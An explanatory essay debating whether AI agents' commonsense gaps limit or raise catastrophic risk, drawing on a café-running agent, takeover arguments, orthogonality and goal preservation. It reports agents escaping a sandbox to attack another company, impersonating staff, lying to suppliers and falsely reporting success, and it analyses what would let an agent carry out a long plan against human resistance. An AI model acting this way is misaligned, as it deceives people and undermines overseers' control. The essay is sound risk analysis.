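# Whether Commonsense Deficits Make Advanced AI Agents Safer or More Dangerous

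## Common sense, ability and harm in AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. Agents can now do work that takes people years to learn, but they still make mistakes that few adults would make. People who study the dangers of AI disagree about whether a poor grasp of everyday life would make an agent too clumsy to do great harm or lead it to do great harm by mistake.

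A café in Stockholm shows the pattern on a small scale. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents with real money, opened the café in April 2026 and had an agent nicknamed Mona run it. Brooks (2026) reported in *The barista is human* that the agent set up electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. In its first week of stocking the café, it also ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. When the baristas told it they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. That detail comes from Andon Labs' own account, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. By November, the café was logging fewer than 10 purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running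 a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, although new cafés can lose money for many reasons unrelated to mistakes like the egg order.

### What common sense means

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave the field its first definition of common sense. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed a program called the advice taker. Programmers normally give a machine a list of commands, but McCarthy wanted people to instruct the advice taker more as they instruct each other, by describing the situation and briefly saying what they want. This only works if the program fills in the rest, so he said a program has common sense if it works out for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows.

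A consequence is "immediate" if reaching it doesn't take a long chain of reasoning, as when someone goes from "there is no stove" to "we can't fry eggs". "Sufficiently wide" is vaguer. McCarthy's definition doesn't specify what range of consequences is enough, but the natural standard is the range an ordinary adult would infer.

Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, argued that the field had taken the wrong lesson from this and spent decades collecting facts. They pointed to Cyc, a project that has stored millions of pieces of everyday knowledge without producing a system that behaves sensibly in general. When you tell someone to use a little common sense, they argued, you want that person to let what they know affect what they do next, not to recall whether a grizzly bear weighs more than a wheelbarrow. They defined common sense as the ability to use everyday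 knowledge effectively for practical ends, so a system could hold a vast number of facts and still lack it.

*AI with Common Sense* (Bauer, 2024) distinguishes eight meanings of "common sense", including Aristotle's faculty that joins the five senses and a moral sensibility shared by members of a community. Bauer places most AI research under another meaning, a stock of knowledge that everybody recognises and can reason from. For judging agents, the useful definition of common sense is everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes, and the use of that knowledge to see the obvious consequences of an act and what a request leaves unsaid. A commonsense deficit is a failure to have or use such knowledge where an ordinary adult would.

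Objects, people and purposes are worth keeping apart, because an agent can be good with one and bad with another. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gave an example of each:

- **Physical.** If a speaker knocks a glass of water off the podium, everyone knows that the glass will break and that the water won't splash ten feet. Nobody solves the equations of fluid flow to find this out.
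- **Social.** A patient may refuse a medicine that tastes bad unless someone convinces him that he needs it.
- **Purpose.** You hire a man to build a bird cage and he builds it without a top. A judge will let you refuse to pay, since birds fly. But if he builds the top and you complain that your bird is a penguin, the judge will side with him, because you should have mentioned it.

Nearly every request relies on the convention, illustrated by the bird cage, that people mention the unusual and leave out the usual. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), from the US defence research agency DARPA, divides common sense slightly differently, into intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and the common facts an average adult knows. Purposes could go under psychology in that scheme, but they have their own category here because agents work from requests. Mona made a physical mistake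 when it proposed putting eggs in a high-speed oven, a social one when it messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces, and one about purpose when it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

### Skill, goals and exposure

AI programs had expert skill without common sense long before today's agents. McCarthy's main example in 1983 was Mycin, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. Within its specialty, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. Yet if a user told Mycin that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before then.

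McCarthy thought Mycin could still be useful. A physician would know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it, so the user supplied the common sense that the program lacked. An AI agent weakens that arrangement because a person may see only some of its steps, or none. An agent usually consists of a language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text, and software that gives the model access to files and tools. The model reads the request and chooses an action, then the software carries it out and returns the result. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the software stops it.

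By late 2026, AI agents were writing code and drafting legal briefs, but the best of them finished only 62.5% of the ordinary chores in a new test called ShellBench, according to *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026). They were also managing people. In August, an agent called Luna, which runs a shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Agents had also reached ordinary households, with more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada setting up Meta's personal agent, Muse, within six weeks of its October launch, according to *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成* (林, 2026).

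Arguments about whether such systems are dangerous often run together four things that can vary separately.

*Skill* is how well an agent does a particular kind of task, such as getting a permit or writing a program. *Common sense* is the everyday knowledge described above and the use of it. Mycin was highly skilled but had almost no common sense.

An agent's *goals* are the outcomes it steers toward. Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably and to be friendly, and there was nothing wrong with either goal. Good common sense doesn't guarantee good goals. A con artist, for example, has plenty of common sense and relies on it to make a living.

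*Exposure* is how many consequential actions people entrust to agents and how much damage each action could do. It depends on the people who deploy an agent as much as on the agent itself. Chess programs have no common sense, but Brachman and Levesque observed that this may not matter much for a system whose whole world is a board and its pieces. Exposure is much higher when businesses give an agent their email, customer records and internal messages and then tell it to "improve our marketing", as Voloshin (2026) described in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*. He imagined a small jewelry maker who asks an agent to increase the firm's visibility. The agent signs deals with large retailers for more jewelry than the owner could produce. A chatbot with the same misunderstanding would have written a bad marketing plan, which the owner could have thrown away.

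Distinguishing between common sense, skill and exposure helps prevent hasty conclusions. Concluding from the egg example that agents can't be dangerous mistakes a gap in common sense for a lack of skill and ignores exposure.

### Missing, unused and disregarded knowledge

An agent's foolish action can have different causes. Suppose a user tells an agent to free 100 gigabytes on a laptop. The largest files are family photographs in a folder that an online service syncs with the family's other devices, so deleting them from the laptop deletes them everywhere. The agent deletes them and reports success, and the family has no other copy.

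In one version of the story, the agent is *missing* knowledge. It doesn't know that deleting a file from a synchronised folder also deletes the online copy, so it mistakes that copy for a backup.

In another version, the agent has *unused* knowledge. It would explain the rule correctly if asked, but it sorts the files by size and deletes from the top without considering the rule.

The knowledge is instead *disregarded* if the agent considers that the photographs will vanish from every device and that the family would want to keep them, but deletes them anyway because this is the quickest way to reach 100 gigabytes.

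("Know" is a convenient word here and implies nothing about consciousness. An agent knows a fact, in this sense, if it can state the fact or act on it in at least some suitable circumstances.)

The loss is the same in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Teaching the agent how synchronised folders work would help only if it didn't already know. A reminder just before the deletion should help an agent that knows the rule but fails to apply it, and should make little difference to one that has already weighed the rule and gone ahead. A rough way to tell the causes apart is therefore to ask the agent about the fact in a neutral setting, then repeat the task with a reminder. This test is imperfect because a reminder can also hint that somebody is watching, and an agent might behave better for that reason alone.

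Language models have often failed to use knowledge they have. On Quanta Magazine's podcast episode *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi described asking ChatGPT how long 30 pieces of clothing take to dry in the sun if five take five hours. It wrongly answered 30 hours. The error later disappeared, but it returned when she reworded the question. It disappeared again, then returned when she asked about a shirt and a pair of trousers with different drying times. She pointed out that a person who understands drying in the sun doesn't need to relearn it for each wording. Those were older models, but *BrainBench* (2026) reached a similar diagnosis after testing eight leading models on 100 very easy brainteasers. It attributed their errors to following shortcuts that usually work, rather than to a lack of knowledge about the world.

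Agents complicate this, because the fact that matters is often in a file they haven't opened. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements that users expect but don't state. In one example, which resembles the laptop story, the request "Delete old documents to free up space" tacitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. The agent could find what it needed in every task by looking around, but even the best model met all the unstated requirements in fewer than half of the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reviewed 156 partly failed attempts, and one recurring pattern was that agents acted on what they saw first without looking for context. Such an agent doesn't know, for example, that a file has no backup. An ordinary adult might not know this either, but would know to check. So an agent can lack a fact because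 it had the common sense to check and didn't use it.

Forgetting also makes the distinction harder to draw. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that this limit probably explains Mona's strange orders, because the agent has no record of earlier purchases once they drop out of the window. Luna had likewise lost track of a policy it had written, and needed a reminder of it before the dismissal. The mix of causes also seems to vary between models. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, compared two models with similar overall scores and found that gaps in information accounted for 46.3% of one model's classified failures and 24.9% of the other's.

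### Accident, deliberate harm and catastrophe

An *accident* is harm that serves neither the user's purpose nor any goal the agent is pursuing. *Deliberate harm* is harm that an agent does as a means to a goal, or knowingly accepts in order to reach one. Losing the photographs is an accident if the agent didn't know the rule about synchronised folders or didn't apply it. If the agent weighed the loss and went ahead, the harm was deliberate, even though the agent didn't wish the family harm. Harm that the user wanted, as when a criminal directs an agent to rob someone, is misuse, which is a separate issue.

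Google DeepMind researchers make nearly the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when it causes harm without realising it. They judge severe harm to be significantly less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

An agent's conduct doesn't always show whether it meant to deceive or made a social blunder. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* mentions that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. The same emails could be deliberate deception, if the agent used the false names to get its way with the officials, or a blunder like the late-night messages, if it treated the name at the bottom of an email as a formality.

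The size of a harm is a separate question from its cause. Most harm from agents so far is local, meaning that it falls on one household, one firm or one set of customers, though it can still be very bad for them. A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of very many deaths or a lasting loss of human control. An *existential catastrophe* is one from which humanity could not recover. Some authors use "catastrophic" far more loosely. The "catastrophic risk" tasks in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test concern irreversible acts such as deleting someone's files, so a high failure rate on them isn't evidence about mass death. Deliberate harm can also be small. In an earlier Andon Labs simulation, an agent running a vending machine business lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal.

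People disagree about whether an accident could become a catastrophe, and whether an agent that makes mistakes about things as simple as eggs could cause one on purpose. Some hold that agents that understand the world so poorly are too incompetent to cause a catastrophe. Others hold that any agent able to cause a catastrophe would have common sense, so the mistakes of today's agents are weak evidence about what it would be like. Still others hold that capable agents with gaps in common sense cause accidents at scale, and that the harm grows as people entrust more to them.

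## The argument that agents without common sense are too incompetent to cause catastrophe

The best-known holder of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. He said that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and that they aren't as smart as a house cat. Earlier that year, a researcher leaving OpenAI had stressed the need to learn how to control machines much smarter than people. LeCun replied that somebody should first find a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

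Set out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to carry out a long plan while people resisted it.
2. Each step of the plan would require knowledge of how the world works.
3. An agent with commonsense deficits fails some of the steps and doesn't notice.
4. Therefore, such an agent can't complete the plan.

LeCun's argument is mainly about planning. The Decoder reported that, in a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, he argued that AI becomes dangerous only if it becomes autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't truly plan. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models are "just never going to get there" with everyday tasks that take a little common sense and planning. He made an exception for mathematics and programming, where he thinks reasoning is mostly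 manipulating symbols.

LeCun still held this view in October 2026, when he said at a meeting in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24. That July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone directing the attack. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what people asked of them and that OpenAI had horribly designed its sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack, but that doesn't show that the agents were incompetent. To get out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, they had to complete several steps and get past some defences.

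Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, argues in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post for the magazine Communications of the ACM, that language models can't carry out a harmful plan. He reasons that any entity setting out to cause harm has to devise a plan made up of subgoals, and has to know that it has achieved each subgoal before moving on to the next. To know this, it has to be able to tell what is true now that wasn't true before. Saba holds that language models can't do this because they compute statistical regularities in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. He grants that people could still come to harm by trusting what a model tells them.

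Saba's argument fits a chatbot better than an agent. When an agent tries to log in to an account, the software returns a message that shows whether the password worked. The agent doesn't need a theory of truth to react to that message. The argument also implies that an agent couldn't finish any job with several steps, because it could never tell whether it had finished a step, yet Mona managed to get a café open.

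A narrower version of his claim still holds. Agents are likely to go wrong when the result of an action doesn't show whether it worked. An agent that enters a wrong password gets an error message, but one that makes an official suspicious may just get a polite reply.

### The arithmetic of long plans

Suppose that a plan has 200 steps and that every one of them has to succeed. The agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and a failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times:

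0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

So an agent that almost never fails at any one step will fail at the plan about 87% of the time.

Now suppose that the agent notices every failure and can try the failed step once more. A step defeats it only if both attempts fail, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The chance that the whole plan works becomes:

0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

The same calculation for other success rates gives these results:

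| Success at each step | Plan succeeds if the agent notices no failures | Plan succeeds if the agent notices every failure and tries once more |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | less than 1 in a billion | 13% |
| 95% | about 1 in 28,500 | 61% |
| 99% | 13% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 99.98% |

An agent that fails 5% of its steps and catches every failure does much better than one that fails 1% and catches none. The argument therefore depends more on whether agents can recover from failures than on how often they fail, and several things can prevent recovery.

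The agent may overlook some of its failures. With 99% success at each step, an agent that notices half of its failures completes the plan 36% of the time, and one that notices nine in ten completes it 80% of the time. Some steps may also allow only one attempt. If 20 of the 200 steps allow only one and the agent notices every failure in the rest, the chance of success drops from 98% to 80%. A second attempt may also fail in the same way as the first, because the cause was a gap in the agent's knowledge rather than a random slip. If a fifth of its failures are of this kind, the plan succeeds about 66% of the time.

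The lack of common sense that causes an agent's mistake often keeps the agent from noticing it. When Mona suggested the high-speed oven for the eggs, the baristas had to point out the problem. In the example of the family photographs, the agent deletes the files, sees 100 gigabytes of free space and reports success. To recognise this as a failure, it would have to realise that the family wanted to keep the photographs, and if it had realised that, it probably wouldn't have deleted them. This difficulty in noticing mistakes is the best reason to take the incompetence argument seriously, since it suggests that commonsense failures are harder to recover from than a failed login or a crashed program.

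Today's agents also fail far more often than the 99% figure implies. The best one finished 62.5% of the everyday chores in ShellBench. At that rate, an agent with one attempt at each chore would complete a ten-chore plan less than 1% of the time.

A 13% chance of success would still be dangerously high if the plan were to cause a catastrophe. Developers can run many copies of an agent, and if ten copies each tried the 200-step plan independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 76%. This calculation is unrealistic because people who notice the first copy fail can shut down the others and close off the route it tried. So the argument depends on people noticing the agent's failures and on the agent not noticing them.

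### Häggström's objections and the Sokoban solver

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström criticised this argument in a blog post in July 2021 and then in a book chapter, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument* (2022). He objected to people pointing to some silly failure, such as a robot tripping over its own feet, and concluding that nobody needs to worry about machines taking control.

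He made two objections. One is that people tend to use "common sense" as a label for whatever they still do better than AI. When a machine masters one of these abilities, people stop counting it as common sense and point to another. If so, AI will have commonsense failures until it matches people at everything, and the failures can't show that this is far away.

This objection works against people who use the term "common sense" loosely, but it is weaker against those who define it in advance. An agent can then pass or fail a test of common sense, and its developers can't be accused of changing the standard if the test stays the same. The objection also concerns forecasts of when AI will match people, so it doesn't apply to someone who says only that *present* agents are too clumsy to cause a catastrophe.

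Häggström's second objection is that an AI system may not need to match people at everything. He described an AI camera operator that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match but kept following a linesman's bald head. He thought that citing this as proof that AI lacks common sense is no more convincing than an AI citing chess as proof that people lack it, since each is better at some things. He argued that the useful question is which abilities would be enough to seize power from people. He suggested that these probably include the ability to build better AI and the ability to use language, since people exert so much of their control over the world by talking and writing.

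This improves the debate but doesn't settle it. A defender of the incompetence argument can reply that seizing power takes the kind of everyday knowledge that agents lack, because it means dealing with suspicious people in unfamiliar situations.

Häggström used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares, to show that a system might not need such knowledge. The player can't pull a box, so many pushes are irreversible. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021), in *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*, trained a neural network on a large collection of these puzzles. The training program kept choosing puzzles at the edge of what the network could solve. The collection included 225 puzzles that no leading solver had solved, and the new system solved 179 of them, often with plans of several hundred steps.

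Bart Selman then looked into what the network had learned. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he said that it had never learned the concept of a corner. A box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, which human players discover in about a minute. The network learned this separately for each corner, and would push a box into any corner where it hadn't yet seen one get stuck. Selman's students didn't believe him until they ran the experiment.

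A system can be superhuman at making long plans and still lack an obvious insight about what it is planning. Häggström saw no clear reason why a system couldn't also be superhuman at a bigger task, such as taking over the world, while lacking an obvious insight about that task.

The way the solver works suggests some reasons. The program can predict the result of every push exactly, so it can run 1,600 simulations before it chooses a move. It practises on thousands of puzzles, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. After each move, the software checks whether the puzzle is solved, so the program never has to judge this. The puzzle also has no opponent to interfere with the program's plan.

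An agent in open conflict with people couldn't simulate precisely how a government would respond to it or rehearse the conflict thousands of times. Its failures would warn its opponents. It often wouldn't know whether a step had worked, because people can hide what they know and change their minds.

Still, the Sokoban example is more relevant than it first looks, because irreversible mistakes are among the things that ruin long plans, and Sokoban is full of them. The solver can avoid them by searching through possible moves before making a real one. An agent with a good simulation and quick, clear feedback may therefore not need much common sense. We can infer little from Sokoban about an agent that has neither. It therefore matters how much harm an agent could do in settings that are more like Sokoban than politics.

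### Harm that takes little everyday knowledge

Computer networks are one such setting. An attacker's program can often detect at once whether an attempt has worked, and it can usually try again. It can do this without everyday knowledge such as how long laundry takes to dry. Attacks also consist largely of code, and even LeCun exempts code from his doubts about language models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that attackers were using software that security testers had developed to probe their own clients' defences. The software lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively, cost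 little to run and learned instantly from their failures.

That last finding counts directly against the premise that agents fail without noticing. In this kind of work, they do notice, and they adjust.

Failure also matters less when an agent can try many targets. A long plan works only if every step succeeds, but an attacker looking for any vulnerable organisation needs only one attempt to succeed. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into any one organisation and tries 500 of them independently, the chance that it gets into at least one is over 99%. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, similarly attributed the danger to weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a huge scale, not to AI inventing new kinds of attack.

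Other findings from the NCSC support the sceptics. The agents exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave a typical attacker no ability that wasn't already available. They were noisy, so they were easy to detect, and basic good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The noise looks like the clumsiness that the incompetence argument predicts, although the agency warned that future tools might emphasise stealth more. By December, the agency had also published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

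These attacks show that agents without much common sense can seriously harm people who are trying to stop them, but not that such agents could cause a catastrophe. The theft of a database is far less severe than mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and causing either would require acting on the physical world while the people in charge of it tried to recover.

Persuasion is a harder case for the sceptics, because it seems to depend on understanding people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had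 chosen their own issues, done research, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. In the last study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to a charity.

The AI advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly, not from deeper insight into human nature. After coaching, expert humans could match an AI system that was limited to human speed and message length. So an agent may be able to influence people without the social sense a person would need to do it equally well.

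But these experiments used text conversations, and the AI only had to change an opinion or get a donation. Someone who wants to seize power has to keep allies loyal for months, notice when one of them is lying and avoid alarming everyone else. An agent that messages its staff late at night, as Mona did, might be very persuasive in conversation and still be unable to do any of this. The experiments weaken the claim that agents are too clumsy to influence people, but they leave open whether agents could keep that influence when others were working against them.

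### When a person supplies the common sense

The incompetence argument is about agents that act on their own. It is much weaker when a person directs the agent, because the person can supply the common sense it lacks, as a physician could for Mycin. A criminal directing an agent can see that a step has failed, tell the agent to try something else, and stop it from doing anything ridiculous.

Such a person moves the agent from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. With 95% success at each step, that raises the chance of completing the plan from about 1 in 28,500 to 61%. He needs no special expertise if the agent's mistakes are ones that any adult would catch.

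AI-assisted hacking already works partly in this way, with people choosing the goals and agents doing the work. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC's annual review judged that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally but very likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

However, a person can supply only the knowledge and skills he has. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real biology laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

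The novices presumably had ordinary common sense, so a lack of it can't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which beginners lack and which is hard to learn from text. If so, adding a person to an AI system helps most when the person and the system have different weaknesses. A hacker with little technical knowledge and an agent with little common sense could make up for each other's gaps. Pairing a novice with a model would help less in a laboratory, because both lack practical skill.

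The trial offers some reassurance about novices using mid-2025 models, but models have improved a lot since then. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit, and it can't show how much AI would help someone who already has the practical skill but lacks something else.

Misuse requires a person who wants to cause harm, and the police can find and arrest that person. This offers some protection, because such people are scarce and run risks. But that protection has little to do with the agent's clumsiness, so it doesn't support the incompetence argument.

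### How long the incompetence would last

LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell both argued in a 2023 public debate that AI poses no existential threat, but for different reasons. According to *Munk AI debate*, a commentary by someone on the other side, LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in five to 20 years through methods other than language models, and he expected people to solve the safety problems along the way. Mitchell thought AI capable of posing such a threat wouldn't arrive in the foreseeable future.

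LeCun, then, sees incompetence as a temporary protection, and he is trying to end it. His company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion to build systems that predict the consequences of their actions. In his debate with Brown, he proposed giving these systems fixed goals and guardrails against particular actions. According to the commentary, LeCun's approach would instead produce machines that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. If that is right, giving machines common sense would remove the protection without replacing it.

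Mitchell's position avoids this difficulty, but it requires great confidence about the future. The commentary argues that nobody should be 99% sure that a development in AI is more than 30 years away. It points out that 30 years earlier, the methods behind today's systems were obscure, and that researchers are working on many approaches besides language models.

The commentary also separates factual common sense, such as knowing that mice are smaller than elephants, from moral common sense, such as knowing that it's wrong to murder a friend for his belongings. Some people understand the moral rule but aren't moved by it. The incompetence argument concerns only factual common sense. An agent that learned all the everyday facts but didn't care about the moral rules would no longer be too incompetent to carry out a harmful plan, and it would have no reason of its own to refuse one.

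LeCun doesn't regard the incompetence as harmless, even while it lasts. In Seoul, he asked how anyone could make sure that a system will act safely or accomplish its task if it can't predict the consequences of its own actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He had been blunter in April, when he told an audience at Brown University that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of what they do, and that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*). He was talking about agents with ordinary jobs. The premise that a catastrophe takes a long plan against resistance applies to intended harm, but an agent can cause an accident without planning any harm.

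## The argument that an agent able to cause catastrophe would have common sense

LeCun's doubts mostly concern current agents. Other critics grant, at least for the sake of argument, that people might one day build a machine able to outwit everyone. But they object to the many stories in which such a machine causes a disaster by misunderstanding a simple request, because they think a machine that clever would know what people meant.

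### The singularity paradox

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) named this puzzle the "Singularity Paradox" in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* The singularity is when machines overtake human intelligence and start to improve themselves. Yampolskiy described the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". Suppose that scientists order such a machine to make all people happy. A person would take the order to mean giving people health, money, loving relationships and so on. But the machine could satisfy the literal wording by killing everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy. It could also lobotomise people, surgically fix permanent smiles on their faces or give them a daily cocktail of drugs. Yampolskiy expected it to choose whichever method was quickest or cheapest.

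In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker dismisses the danger of an AI that is smart enough to cause catastrophe but lacks common sense. He considers an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains but so dim that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. They also require engineers who would give it control without testing it, which is a point about safety practice. In Pinker's view, engineers couldn't forget to install the ability to balance conflicting goals, or to work out what a speaker means in context, because these abilities are part of intelligence itself.

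The complaint is older than Pinker's essay. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, traces it to a 2006 dispute between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learned about happiness from pictures of smiling people and then filled the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard couldn't see how an AI could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

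The argument is that an agent able to overpower people would have to understand them, and that an agent with this understanding would do what they meant.

It is fairly safe to infer understanding from ability when people are resisting the agent. The Sokoban solver made long plans without the concept of a corner, but it faced only a maze. An agent that had to keep eight billion people from switching it off would need to predict what they would tolerate, and it could hardly do that if it believed they wanted lobotomies.

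The inference that a machine will do what people mean because it understands them is much less safe, for a reason Pinker himself gives. A page or so before he discusses the dam, he criticises people who expect a superintelligent AI to want to dominate humanity. He says they confuse intelligence with motivation, since being smart isn't the same as wanting something. If he is right, a machine could work out exactly what the dam's owners meant and still not want to do it. Pinker can reply that engineers would build the machine to want what its users want. That may be true, but it depends on the engineers succeeding, so it doesn't show that a scenario in which they fail is self-refuting.

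### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, looked for the contradiction in the logic of the argument instead of in its stories. The two philosophers reconstruct the standard case for existential risk from AI out of two premises:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people couldn't control it.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

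The second premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have making paper clips as its only goal.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but that they use "intelligence" in different senses. The first is about *general* intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. The second is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal set by someone else. If so, the argument is invalid, like one that uses "bank" to mean a lender in the first premise and a riverside in the second.

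The argument can be repaired only if both premises are true under the same meaning of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon first try general intelligence. People can think about their goals, judge them inadequate and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand might one day ask why. A machine with much greater general intelligence than people should be able to ask this too, so it is no longer obvious that it would keep just any goal it was given.

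They then consider instrumental intelligence. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody. A chess program has no knowledge of anything beyond its board, not even of what the pieces look like. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it could play better with more computing power or that it can't win if someone switches it off.

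Müller and Cannon describe this as moving between narrower and wider *frames*, where a frame is whatever an agent treats as relevant to the problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess against a small child also changes frames, and may let the child win because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game.

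That chess game illustrates common sense about purposes, because the adult knows what the game is for, which the rules of chess don't mention. Müller and Cannon's account therefore implies that the ability that would make a chess program dangerous is close to the ability that would let it understand the purpose of a request.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary successor to the Go program AlphaGo. In the usual stories, such a player can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and can conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Yet it supposedly cannot think that a win by skill is more honourable than a win by bribery, that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided, or that some things matter more than Go. They find this line arbitrary, and ask why a program that can see that banks and bribes are relevant to winning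 would not also see that its goal is open to question.

They also consider a machine that recognizes that its goal is wrong but has no motivation to change it. They doubt that this possibility saves the argument. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at all motivated to do it, and a machine with no motivation at all might not threaten anyone.

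### Häggström's reply

Häggström, who had used the Sokoban solver against the incompetence argument, answered Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (September 2021). He accepts that a superintelligent machine could think about its goals, but denies that this would usually lead it to change them.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If it were prompted to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would have to compare the two by the only standard it has at that moment, the number of paper clips. Keeping its present goal will nearly always lead to more of them, so it would keep that goal. Häggström calls this goal integrity. Defenders of the standard argument count it, along with staying switched on and acquiring resources, among the *convergent instrumental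 goals*, which would help an agent achieve almost any final goal.

He does describe an exception, in which a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paper clip maker. The captor offers to build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips if the paper clip maker changes its goal, and threatens to destroy it and every paper clip the captor finds if it refuses. The paper clip maker agrees and rewrites its goal, because doing so produces more paper clips.

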